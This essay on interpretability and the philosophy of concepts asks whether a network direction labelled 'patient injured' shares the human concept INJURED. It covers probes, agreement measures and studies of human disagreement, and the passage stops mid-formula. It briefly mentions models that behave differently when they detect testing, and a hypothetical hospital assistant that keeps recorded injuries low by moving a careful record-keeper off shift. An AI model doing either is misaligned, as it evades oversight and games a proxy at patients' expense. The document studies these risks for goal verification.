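# When a machine's concept and a human's concept are the same concept

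## What does it mean to ask whether a machine shares a human concept?

A concept is what a thinker uses to think of something as belonging to a kind. A nurse who finds a man on the floor of a ward and judges that he is hurt is using the concept INJURED. (Capitals stand for the concept, not the English word.) Philosophers have argued for more than a century, mostly about people, over what makes a concept in one mind the same as a concept in another. The question now also arises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. Researchers look for internal patterns that go along with some property of the input, and usually name them with human words such as "sentiment" or "airplane". These names imply that the network's concepts and ours are the same.

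That matters because people rely on the names. One hope for interpretability is goal verification, which means establishing a trained system's goals with evidence beyond its own statements. Observing behaviour provides only part of that evidence. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may have learned to recognise test conditions and behave differently in them. So inspectors look inside the model, and they have to put what they find into words.

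### A goal found in a hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital runs an AI assistant that reads every patient's notes and proposes rotas, bed moves and treatment plans. An inspector wants to know what its goal is. Inside the network she finds a pattern that grows stronger when the notes describe a patient who has come to harm, and she labels it "patient injured". She then finds that the more a plan would strengthen this pattern, the more firmly the assistant avoids the plan. She concludes that the assistant has the goal "no patient is injured".

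She has found a pattern that the assistant keeps low. Only the label she chose connects it to injuries. If the pattern represents INJURED, she has read the goal correctly. But everything the assistant knows about the wards comes from records, so the pattern might instead represent RECORDED AS INJURED. It might also represent LIKELY TO LEAD TO A COMPLAINT, or a concept English has no word for. An assistant that aims to keep recorded injuries low can succeed by preventing falls or by moving the most conscientious record-keeper off the night shift. As long as the staff record every injury and the assistant has no influence over who records what, INJURED and RECORDED AS INJURED would lead it to behave in much the same way.

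### What there is to find inside a network

A neural network turns its input, here a page of notes, into long lists of numbers through a series of stages called layers. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Researchers once hoped each number, or "neuron", would have a single meaning, but Barez and colleagues explain that one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection.

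Much current work therefore looks at directions. If a layer produces *d* numbers for an input x, they form a point h(x) in a space of *d* dimensions. A direction φ is a line in that space along which the network may encode a property. Multiplying the matching entries of φ and h(x) and adding the results gives the product φ · h(x), a single score for how far x lies along the line. The inspector's "patient injured" is a direction of this kind. The idea that networks encode concepts as directions is a working hypothesis, one of several that Barez and colleagues say nobody has yet rigorously proven.

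This report often refers to two tools for finding directions. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a network's activations. For example, given activations for notes labeled as describing injured or uninjured patients, it learns a direction that separates the two groups. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is called a "feature", and someone then has to inspect and name it. People supply the words for both tools, by labeling examples before training a probe and by naming features after training a sparse autoencoder.

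### Vehicle and content

Researchers use the word "feature" for both parts of a model and properties of its input. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses from the literature, all of them parts of a model: a single neuron, a direction, a dictionary element of a sparse autoencoder, and a node in a circuit, where a circuit is a part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers also use the word for properties of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. They recommend the standard philosophical distinction between a vehicle, which is the physical or computational item that carries a concept, and its content, which is what the item represents. The inspector's direction is a vehicle. She can measure it precisely,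 but she has to infer its content.

She cannot tell what the direction represents just by looking at what it responds to, because it responds to too many things. In the hospital assistant, it correlates with injuries, entries in the incident log, and the word "fracture". Williams and colleagues introduce the problem by asking what makes a state represent cats rather than cat-shaped things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) requires any serious theory of representation to explain how a state can have one determinate content when it stands in causal and statistical relations to many things.

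A real case of this comes from image recognition. One method for detecting concepts in networks had found that a network trained to classify scenes had acquired the concept "airplane" while learning to recognise airfields and hangars. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, objects that the same region of the picture supports other readings, and that the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see a plane. He thinks letting the user choose the examples helps to some extent, but a set of examples still leaves the meaning of a concept underdetermined. The inspector has the same problem. She presumably drew her examples of injured patients from the hospital's files, so every one of them is also a patient whom somebody recorded as injured, and more examples from the same files would not help her tell which concept the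 machine has learned.

The two readings differ in what counts as a mistake. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts three conditions from an earlier paper by Harding that a pattern of activations must meet to be a representation. Something in the input must cause the pattern, the pattern must cause some of the model's behaviour, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent. Suppose that a patient is injured in a fall at night, nobody writes it down, and the score on the direction stays low. The low score misrepresents the ward if the direction's content is that a patient is injured, but it is correct if the content is that the records show an injury.

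### What a concept is, for philosophers and for engineers

Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023), an encyclopedia entry, sets out the main options. Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, items in the mind that combine into thoughts rather as words combine into sentences. Some philosophers, often under Wittgenstein's influence, think that talk of such items explains nothing. They take concepts to be abilities, so that having the concept CAT is being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Others take concepts to be abstract objects, usually what the logician Gottlob Frege called *senses*, which are ways of presenting a thing. On this view, "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" present the same man in different ways, which is why a person can learn something on hearing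 that Orwell is Blair but not on hearing that Orwell is Orwell.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke turned this into a test, which Margolis and Laurence quote. Two concepts are distinct if and only if substituting one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. The rival concepts in the hospital example are distinct by this test. "Every injured patient is injured" is uninformative, but "Every injured patient is recorded as injured" would be informative to the hospital's auditors.

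The inspector may not have to settle what concepts are before she asks whether the assistant shares one of hers. A machine could not share a concept that was a particular item in somebody's brain, because a line in a space of activations is not a pattern of firing in brain cells. Peacocke raised a similar worry about people, that one concept might correspond to different mental representations in different individuals. Margolis and Laurence reply that representations come in types. Two speakers make different sounds when they say "chair" but utter the same word, and in the same way two minds can hold two instances of one concept. This reply makes room for the machine too, but it leaves open what puts two items into the same type. The other views face a similar question, such as which abilities make up INJURED or which sense a given vehicle expresses.

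*Concepts* (Khalidi, 2023), a chapter of a book on the categories of cognitive science, separates five questions that research on concepts tends to mix up: what kind of entity a concept is, what gives it its identity (what makes it the concept of an apple rather than an orange), how thinkers acquire it, what it takes to possess it, and what happens when a thinker activates it. The inspector's question is about identity, and she can make a lot of progress on it without settling what kind of entity a concept is.

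Engineers use the word "concept" more loosely, and their definitions differ. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, even if it has no natural description in human terms. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) is more permissive. It defines a machine concept as any property whose value some function of the machine determines for every input, so even "neuron 1383 fires" qualifies. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead defines a concept by human recognition, so an expert with enough context must be able to tell whether it is present in a piece of text.

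On the permissive definition, the inspector's direction is automatically a concept, but whether that concept is INJURED remains to be found out. The demanding definition requires a human to recognise the concept, but this does not distinguish INJURED from RECORDED AS INJURED. An expert who reads ward notes can confirm that the direction is high on notes about injuries, but she would give the same verdict for either concept, since notes about injuries are records of injuries.

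Concepts can also be compared formally. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) defines a concept as a function that gives every input a real-number score. A person and a model each have their own function for a word such as "size", and the two functions are aligned if they change in the same direction, even by different amounts. If enlarging the apple in a picture raises the person's score for size but lowers the model's, the model does not use the word as the person does. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) instead defines a concept as a set of sentences paired with the set of objects that satisfy them, so the concept "red" pairs a sentence such as "this is red" with all the red things.

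### Extension, intension, conception

The set of things to which a concept in fact applies is its extension. The extension of INJURED, within the hospital, is the patients who really are injured. The intension of a concept is what it applies to in every possible situation, and not only the actual one. If the hospital's record-keeping happens to be perfect, INJURED and RECORDED AS INJURED have the same extension there. Their intensions still differ, because a patient could fall without anybody writing it down. (Räz uses "intension" more broadly, for the whole meaning of a concept, including such inferences as that a cat is an animal.)

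A concept also differs from a thinker's conception, which is what the thinker believes about the things the concept picks out. A surgeon and a hospital porter must share the concept of injury if they are both to think that a patient is injured and disagree about how serious the injury is. But their conceptions differ, since the surgeon knows far more about injuries and some of the porter's beliefs may be false. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) compares a concept to a key that gives access to a store of information, and insists that the two are distinct.

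Researchers use the word "concept" in different ways, which can mislead. In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, Machery (2010) uses it for the information that comes to mind by default when a person thinks about a category. He offers criteria for when one person has two concepts of the same thing, but none for when two people share a concept, because he doubts that psychology needs them. He may be right about psychology, but goal verification does need such criteria, because the inspector claims that something in the assistant matches something in her.

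The distinction matters in practice for the hospital. If the assistant wrongly believes that bed rails prevent all falls, it may still have the concept INJURED but a poor conception of injuries, and better information would improve its plans. An assistant whose goal involves RECORDED AS INJURED need not be wrong about anything on the wards, and better information about them would not change its goal.

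### The same, or only similar?

Concept identity is all or nothing. *Concepts as shared regulative ideals* gives a strict version with two constraints. Two elements of thought involve different concepts if they do not strike the thinker as obviously about the same thing, or if they refer to different things. The philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor held that concepts must be public, meaning shareable between people, to explain either behaviour or communication. Lalumera, in *Are Concepts Public?*, sides with critics who find this demand weaker than Fodor supposed.

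Similarity comes in degrees, and many people have found it the more realistic thing to ask for. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, describe the proposal in order to examine it: if nobody can say when two meanings are the same, perhaps semantics can make do with how alike they are. For machines, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect no more than overlap. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single activation in a language model that tracked the sentiment of film reviews reasonably well. They would rather give it a new word, sentiment-M, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably departs from ours in systematic ways. (That machines and people conceptualise the world differently is a premise of their paper. They do not try to prove it.)

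The hospital example shows why similarity is an uncomfortable standard. INJURED and RECORDED AS INJURED are very similar, since they apply to nearly the same patients and support many of the same inferences, but they differ in the cases the inspector is there to rule out. But if the standard is strict identity, it is not clear that any two doctors meet it.

Relabelling the direction "injured-M" would keep the inspector honest, but she cannot approve a goal in a word whose meaning nobody knows. Somebody has to learn the word. Hewitt and colleagues point to chess, where researchers extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero that went beyond human play and taught them to four top grandmasters. How would one know that a grandmaster had learned the same concept? *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* suggests checking how accurately the person predicts the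 machine's concept on new examples. That check already assumes a criterion of sameness, and there are several to choose from:

- Two concepts are the same if they have the same extension.
- Two concepts are the same if they have the same intension, so that they would apply to the same things however the world had turned out.
- Two concepts are the same if they have the same inferential role, meaning that the same inferences lead to and from the thoughts that contain them.
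- Two concepts are the same, or similar enough, if each has a corresponding place in the layout of its owner's other concepts.
- Two concepts are the same if they have the right shared causes and history in the world outside the thinker, a criterion that belongs to externalism, the view that what a concept is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, history or community.
- Two concepts are the same if their vehicles play the same causal role, so that altering the one changes what its owner goes on to do in the way that altering the other would.

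## Is it enough that both concepts apply to the same things?

The simplest criterion on that list is sameness of extension, under which two concepts are the same if they apply to the same things. To apply it at the hospital, the inspector checks whether the direction she labelled "patient injured" is high for injured patients and low for everybody else. If it is, then on this view the assistant has the concept INJURED.

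One advantage of this criterion is that anyone can check whether it is met by presenting cases and comparing verdicts. Two inspectors who disagree about the assistant can go through the same list of cases, and neither has to trust the other's intuition about the machine. The criterion also assumes nothing about how a mind is built, so the same test works for a nurse, a sniffer dog and a neural network. Some people in machine learning go further and define a concept as a membership predicate, a rule that puts each thing inside or outside a boundary. On their view, a network has the concept CAT if it reliably tells pictures of cats from other pictures, and nothing more is required. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, makes the weaker claim that sorting is one essential role of a concept. For example, somebody who has learned METRO can decide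 fairly competently whether something is a metro.

### Measuring agreement

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn the criterion into a formula. Take a unit of a network, which may be a neuron or a direction like the inspector's. Let f(x) be 1 if the unit is strongly active on the input x, and 0 if it is not. Let c(x) be 1 if the human concept applies to x, and 0 if it does not. (Somebody has to supply c(x), and people's verdicts differ.) The unit and the concept agree to the degree

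P(f(x) = c(x)),

which is the probability that they give the same value on a random input. Nobody can run every input, so researchers take a finite set and count the share on which the two values match.

Researchers call this share accuracy, and it is a poor measure when a concept rarely applies. If one ward note in a thousand describes an injured patient, a unit that never fires agrees with INJURED on 99.9% of the notes. Other measures leave out the cases where the unit and the concept are both 0. Yan and colleagues simulated two pairs of a unit and a concept, with the unit active on 5% of inputs in both pairs. The scores below follow from the probabilities they chose.

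| Measure | What it captures | Concept applies to 5% of inputs | Concept applies to 0.1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of inputs on which the two match | 96% | 95% |
| Overlap (intersection over union) | inputs where both are 1, as a share of those where at least one is | 43% | 2% |
| Correlation | how far the two vary together, from −1 to 1 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

The two pairs have almost the same accuracy, but the rare concept and its unit hardly overlap. The unit activates on nine in ten of the rare concept's cases, so someone who checked only those cases would be satisfied with the match. But the concept is absent from 98% of the inputs that activate the unit.

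*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 measures of how well a label fits a unit, using two sanity checks. Each check spoils a correct label. One makes it too narrow by deleting half of its positive cases at random, and the other makes it too broad by adding as many wrong cases as there were right ones. A sound measure should give the spoiled label a lower score. Accuracy failed both checks. Only five measures passed both: correlation, cosine similarity (a close relative of correlation), overlap, the F1 score (which always ranks labels in the same order as overlap), and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many false alarms a unit raises as it catches more of the true cases.

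One method that fails is perhaps the most common in the field. Researchers show people the inputs that activate a unit most and ask whether the label fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only for pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The three pictures that activate it all show pets, which are also animals, so "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score. Overlap gives "pet" a score of 1 and "animal" 0.5. On neurons whose function the researchers already knew, correlation ranked correct labels above incorrect ones better than any other measure, scoring 0.88 out of a possible 1. Looking only at top activations scored 0.67.

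Even with a good measure of agreement, somebody has to decide how much is enough. Two concepts have the same extension only if they agree completely, and real units fall far short of that. Freiesleben examined the numbers behind Network Dissection, the method that found the "airplane" concept in a network trained on scenes. Under this method, a unit counted as detecting a concept at an overlap of 4%, and even the best examples its inventors displayed reached only 30%. In one network, up to 37 units counted as detectors of "airplane".

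### Choosing the cases

Agreement is measured over a set of inputs, and a different set can give a different result. Yan and colleagues repeatedly drew test images at random from the same pool and used two standard methods to label neurons on each draw. A neuron's most frequent label came up in 91.3% of the draws on average for the most stable combination of method and network, and in 27.8% for the least stable. One neuron's label also changed among "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage" as the set grew from 100 images to 50,000.

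Deliberately constructed cases can reveal more than random ones. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a sparse-autoencoder feature that an earlier method had labelled "third-person singular verbs". The feature did not activate on texts written to fit that label, but it did activate on the word "Hates" in film titles. *SAGE* (2025) reports a feature that activates on locks in computer programs, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once, and checks that it does not activate on a sentence about a man turning the lock on a door. Both papers promote their own labelling methods, so these are probably among their best examples, but they show how an inspector could look for disagreement.

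But the inspector can only look for disagreements that occur to her. Network Dissection picks the best match from a fixed list of concepts. Räz compares it to what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called a bad lot, a limited set in which the best explanation may still be false because the true one is missing. If the inspector's list contains INJURED but not RECORDED AS INJURED, she will choose INJURED whichever of the two concepts the assistant has.

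Now suppose she draws 3,000 notes at random from the hospital's files, a doctor judges each one, and the direction matches the doctor's judgment every time. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of 3,000 matches in a row is (1 − p)^3000. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/3,000, so she can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.1%.

That is a strong result, but it weakens if she found the label by searching. With a thousand candidate labels, one of them may match by luck, and she has to divide her 5% allowance for error among all thousand. The bound then rises to about 0.33%. Yan and colleagues prove a general version of this correction, which also covers imperfect agreement. For a set C of candidate concepts and n independent random inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured accuracy of every candidate lies within

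r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

of its true accuracy. With 3,000 inputs, a thousand candidates and δ = 0.05, r is about 4 percentage points.

A bound of 0.1% is also less reassuring when the concept is rare. If one note in a thousand is about an injured patient, there is a 5% chance that her 3,000 notes contain none, and then a direction that misses every injury would pass.

The more serious limit is that the bound holds only for the kind of case she sampled, and she sampled from the hospital's files, which contain no unrecorded falls. The bound would be even less useful if the assistant's plans made unrecorded injuries more common than they were when she drew the sample.

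### Hearts, rabbits and quus

Even if the inspector could check every actual case, full agreement would not make two concepts the same. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the standard counterexample. As far as anyone knows, every creature with a heart has kidneys, and vice versa, so the concepts CREATURE WITH A HEART and CREATURE WITH KIDNEYS have the same extension, but they are clearly different concepts. They also fail Peacocke's test, since "every creature with a heart has kidneys" is informative and "every creature with a heart has a heart" is not. A machine asked to list the creatures with hearts could go by kidneys and never make a mistake. In a hospital with perfect records, INJURED and RECORDED AS INJURED would likewise be different concepts with the same extension.

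Quine's other example poses a harder problem for the inspector. A linguist is visiting a people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a local says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing does not help, because whoever points at a rabbit also points at a part of it and at a stage of it. The three candidates have different extensions, since a rabbit's ear is not a rabbit. But a test that shows pictures to a network and records whether a unit fires could not distinguish them, because every picture with a rabbit in it has a part of a rabbit in it. So P(f(x) = c(x)) can be 1 while f and c are about different things. The x in the formula is a whole picture or a whole note, and the formula does not specify which thing in the picture the unit has picked out. Räz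 points out that his example of a plane that might be a shiny tube is a case of this kind.

Saul Kripke's "quus" example raises a problem for identifying a concept from finite evidence of any sort. Imagine somebody who has done many additions but never with a number as large as 57. Kripke defines *quus* as an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All of her past answers fit both operations, so they don't settle whether she meant plus, and should answer 125 to 68 + 57, or meant quus, and should answer 5. The fact that she would answer 125 if somebody asked her doesn't settle it either, because she would also get some long sums wrong, and what she would say doesn't by itself determine which of her answers are mistakes.

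A network is easier to deal with than a person in one respect, since a researcher can run it on 68 and 57. That rules out this particular quus, but not the countless others that differ from addition only on inputs nobody has run. The problem about mistakes also remains. When a network that adds small numbers correctly gives wrong sums for large ones, its outputs are consistent both with adding badly and with correctly computing some other function.

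In everyday life nobody worries about quus, because other people are built like us and went to similar schools, so we assume they generalise as we do. The inspector may not be justified in assuming this about the assistant. I think this is why the puzzle matters more in practice for machines than for people.

### From actual cases to possible ones

The usual reply to Quine's example of hearts and kidneys is to compare intensions, or what each concept applies to across possible situations. A creature could have a heart and no kidneys, even if none ever has, so the two concepts have different intensions. This reply works for Quine's example, and researchers can make the same comparison with a network, because it will process an invented case as readily as a real one.

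In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) ran a similar test. He trained many probes to read one property from the activations of two language models, then edited the input text to change a correlated property but not the target. One set of texts was restaurant reviews, labeled separately for the customer's opinion of the service and of the food. The probes were supposed to track opinion of the service, but in their training data the two opinions matched 90% of the time. Among probes with statistically equivalent accuracy, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score by 25% to 63% of the gap between good and bad service, depending on the probe, in one model and by 54% to 83% in the other. A probe's accuracy on ordinary reviews was almost no help in predicting this effect. When Klein trained the probes on data without the correlation, the effect mostly disappeared,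 though some of it remained on the restaurant reviews.

Testing possible cases catches impostors that testing actual cases misses, but it has limits, and more effort would not remove all of them. Klein acknowledges that he could look only for the confusions he had thought of. There is also no natural way to draw possible situations at random, so the 0.1% bound has no counterpart here. The gavagai problem remains, because in every possible situation a rabbit is present exactly when an undetached part of one is. And some distinct concepts, such as TRIANGULAR and TRILATERAL, apply to the same things in every possible situation.

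Some algebra from Klein also applies to the hospital. Let T be 1 if a patient is injured and 0 if not, and let N be 1 if the patient's family is likely to complain and 0 if not. Compare two scores, T and T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. On the second score, every injured patient gets at least 1 and every uninjured patient gets at most α, so a cut-off between α and 1 separates the two groups in every possible situation. The two scores therefore have the same intension when used to sort patients. But the second score also rises when a complaint becomes likely and nobody is hurt. What the assistant avoids depends on the whole score, so a test of how the score sorts patients would miss this difference.

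A deeper difficulty is that intension concerns what a concept *correctly* applies to, whereas tests record what a system responds to. The score on the assistant's direction depends only on the notes, so an unrecorded fall cannot change it. This doesn't prevent the direction from meaning INJURED, since a nurse's verdicts also depend on what she sees and hears, and she still has the concept. When she overlooks a hidden fracture, people say that she has INJURED and made a mistake. To say the same of the assistant, the inspector would already have to know which concept it was applying.

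### What a successful probe shows

In practice, f(x) is often the output of a probe that a researcher has trained on labels for the concept. The probe may have learned the concept during that training, in which case f(x) could match the labels even if the network doesn't have the concept.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They were probing a language model called ELMo for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. They also invented a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. Grammar is no help with this task, so a probe can do well only by memorising words one at a time. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that was itself a small neural network and a much simpler linear probe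 were almost equally accurate on the real tags, at 97.3% and 97.2%. On the random tags they scored 92.8% and 71.2%, so their selectivities were 4.5 and 26 points.

As *Excess Separability* (2026) recounts, later theorists objected that a powerful enough probe can recover any property that is computable from the input, so accuracy means little without a baseline. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the network's activations, which rewards information that is easy to extract. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) then reported a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes this to an assumption behind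 control tasks, that a network's activations cannot contain the answers to a random task. They can, because each random tag depends only on which word it is assigned to, and activations usually preserve the word's identity. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) had the same problem with two measures of sentence structure, for which selectivity was negative throughout training because word identity was so easy to recover.

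Researchers in 2026 still use controls, but they design them around the shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the possible shortcut was a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so the control shuffled labels only among states at the same position. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count the letters in words, uses no control tasks. It tests each probe on words that were not in its training data, so memorising the training words doesn't help.

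A probe that passes a good control shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Freiesleben treats these as separate conditions for representing a concept. The part of the network must be active when the concept applies, and removing or altering that part must disturb what the network does with the concept. The extensional criterion covers only the first condition.

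One of the two conditions can hold without the other. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense was useless for this task, yet probes recovered it from some of the networks with over 80% accuracy, about as well as from networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the ready-made word representations the networks started with. With random starting representations, the probes' accuracy fell to around 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

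Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to close nested brackets in the right order. They could decode how deeply nested each position was from the activations, but erasing that information did not hurt the networks' performance on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the one link through which a closing bracket draws on its matching opener cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link cut it by 0.014. These networks had only two layers, and other interventions in the same paper suggest that the erased directions do help to compute where that link points. *Refit the Probe* (2026) also warns that removing a single direction does not test whether a network needs the information, because the network may hold it elsewhere too. However, a similar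 gap between what can be decoded and what the model uses appears in a larger model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a probe for whether statements are true. Removing features chosen by how the model's activations behaved flipped the model's answers nearly three times as often as removing the features that best matched the probe.

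## How closely do people's concepts agree with each other?

When the inspector compared 3,000 notes with a doctor's verdicts, she counted every mismatch against the assistant. But a second doctor would have disagreed with some of those verdicts. Both doctors have the concept INJURED, so it is too strict to require a machine to agree perfectly with either of them. She needs to know how closely people agree with each other. Psychologists have measured this since the 1970s, mostly with everyday categories such as fruit and furniture.

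### Borderline cases

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked thirty students whether each of 540 things belonged to a category (is an apple a fruit?), and asked them again in a later session. A separate group rated how typical each thing was of its category. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about moderately typical things, such as bookends, and often changed their answers about them. On borderline items, people reversed their answer up to 22% of the time, according to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*.

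Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of these items. More than 95% of the students said yes to 120 of them, and fewer than 5% said yes to 38. The other 324, about two thirds, fell in between. That probably overstates everyday disagreement, because the lists contained many doubtful items. Researchers can also generally predict which items people will split on. After a correction for differences between categories, typicality ratings from one group of students predicted 86% of the variation in how many of the other group said yes. Exceptions included whales and seals, which people rated as more typical of fish than their "yes" votes would suggest.

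People also disagree about strange cases, even when they have been told all the relevant facts. Hampton describes an earlier experiment in which people read about an animal whose parents were both zebras but which, after being fed an experimental diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third of them said it was really a zebra. This is a problem for testing a network on invented cases, since those may be the cases people agree on least.

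### Noise or personal versions

If all this disagreement were noise, people would differ from themselves as much as they differ from others. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou tested this in the 1980s by having students judge how typical various things were of a category, such as archery or baseball as sports, and then repeat the task later. Hampton (2020), in *Investigating Individual Differences in Concepts*, reports Barsalou's results and those of Francis Bellezza, who asked people to list members of categories and to define them, then do both again a week later.

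| Task | Correlation with one's own earlier answers | Correlation with another person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging typicality (Barsalou) | about 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Listing members of a category (Bellezza) | about 0.7 | about 0.4 |
| Defining a category (Bellezza) | about 0.5 | about 0.2 |

In every row, people resemble themselves more than they resemble anyone else, so at least some of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between them.

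Barsalou drew the more radical conclusion from his data that concepts are temporary constructs, which people assemble in working memory to suit the situation. People's typicality judgements do drift. According to a 2012 blog post summarising Barsalou's chapter, people's judgements correlated with their own earlier ones at about 0.92 after an hour, 0.87 after a day and 0.80 after a week or more. The same post criticises his theory as too weak, because almost any behaviour would be consistent with it. The drift also seems to stop, since Hampton reports that the correlation levelled off at around 0.8. That would be surprising if people built each concept afresh.

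People who agree about which examples of a category are typical don't necessarily agree about which features are important to it, although most theories of concepts predict that they would. *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions* (Hampton and Passanisi, 2016) had students judge both. The researchers expected students with similar ideas about typical sports to also have similar ideas about what makes something a sport, but they found no such relationship across five samples. On each task, the pattern of who resembled whom was stable over time, so random answering does not explain the result. The inspector therefore can't conclude from two people's matching verdicts that they agree about what matters to the category, and presumably the same is true of a person and a machine.

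### How many concepts of a finch?

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count the versions of a concept in the population. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each person one target, either an animal or an American politician. Someone whose target was "finch" answered 36 questions twice each, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. A statistical model then sorted people into groups that gave similar answers. It favoured a small number of groups and allowed for people contradicting themselves, which they did on 12% of the repeated questions.

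With about a hundred people per word, the model sorted people into 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Marti and colleagues then applied a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed, and concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants. Two random people had a 14% to 70% chance of falling into the same group for animals, and a 13% to 33% chance for politicians. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes or no to questions such as "Is a finch smart?", gave similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

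Marti and colleagues report that two people agreed on 50% of the similarity questions on average, and on as few as 33% for individual words. These figures are hard to interpret because each question had only two possible answers. If a share p of a large group picks one of them, two random members agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. The paper must therefore be measuring something stricter than the share of matching answers, so the 50% is not directly comparable to the 88% of questions on which people matched their own earlier answer.

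It is also unclear whether the groups differ in their concepts or only in their conceptions, meaning their beliefs about the things a concept covers. Two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin would probably still pick out the same birds as finches, so they may share the concept FINCH and hold different beliefs about finches. Hampton explicitly sets this question aside and says that studies like his may be measuring conceptions. Marti and colleagues reply in part that, on several theories, a word's meaning depends on the features people associate with it. If so, people who associate different features with a word would have different concepts.

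The finding about overconfidence doesn't depend on that dispute. For each question, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They guessed about two thirds whether actual agreement was near 0% or as high as about 80%. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared tended to think they were in the majority. An inspector who labels the test cases herself is therefore likely to overestimate how many other people would label them the same way, and she could get a better estimate by asking them.

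### Abstract and moral concepts

Finches are an easy case. What people want to verify about a machine's goals tends to involve concepts such as HARM, HONESTY or FAIRNESS, on which people probably agree less. *CONcreTEXT norms*, a study of people's judgments of how concrete words are, cites earlier evidence that people agree more on the properties of concrete words than on those of abstract ones. Marti and colleagues point to studies in which moral language and concepts varied with people's politics, and to one in which philosophers applied the concept of knowledge differently from other academics. Much of the standard data cannot show such differences because researchers average it over people. For this reason, *Consensus Paper* (2023), a joint statement by researchers on abstract concepts, calls for studies of individual differences.

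Brain imaging offers some evidence that abstract concepts are partly shared. Vargas and Just (2022), in *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts*, recorded brain activity while native speakers of English and of Mandarin thought about 28 abstract concepts. They described the activity using four dimensions, such as how much social content a concept has, and used these descriptions from one language group to identify concepts from the other group's brain activity. The mean rank accuracy was 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect identification gives 1, so the right concept ranked about tenth among the 28 candidates. That is reliably better than chance, but the concepts could still differ considerably between the groups. The study also compares two language groups, not individual people.

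### The human ceiling

Researchers can allow for human disagreement by judging a machine against the human ceiling, the level of agreement that people reach with each other. To compute the ceiling, they have at least two people label the same cases independently and average the agreement between pairs. They then compute the model's agreement with each person in the same way.

Suppose two nurses each read 1,000 ward notes and decide whether the patient was injured. They agree on 850 notes, or 85%. The assistant, with a cut-off on the score of its "patient injured" direction, agrees with each nurse on 830 notes, or 83%. Some of this agreement is luck, since two people who labelled notes by tossing a coin would agree on about half of them. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, is

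κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

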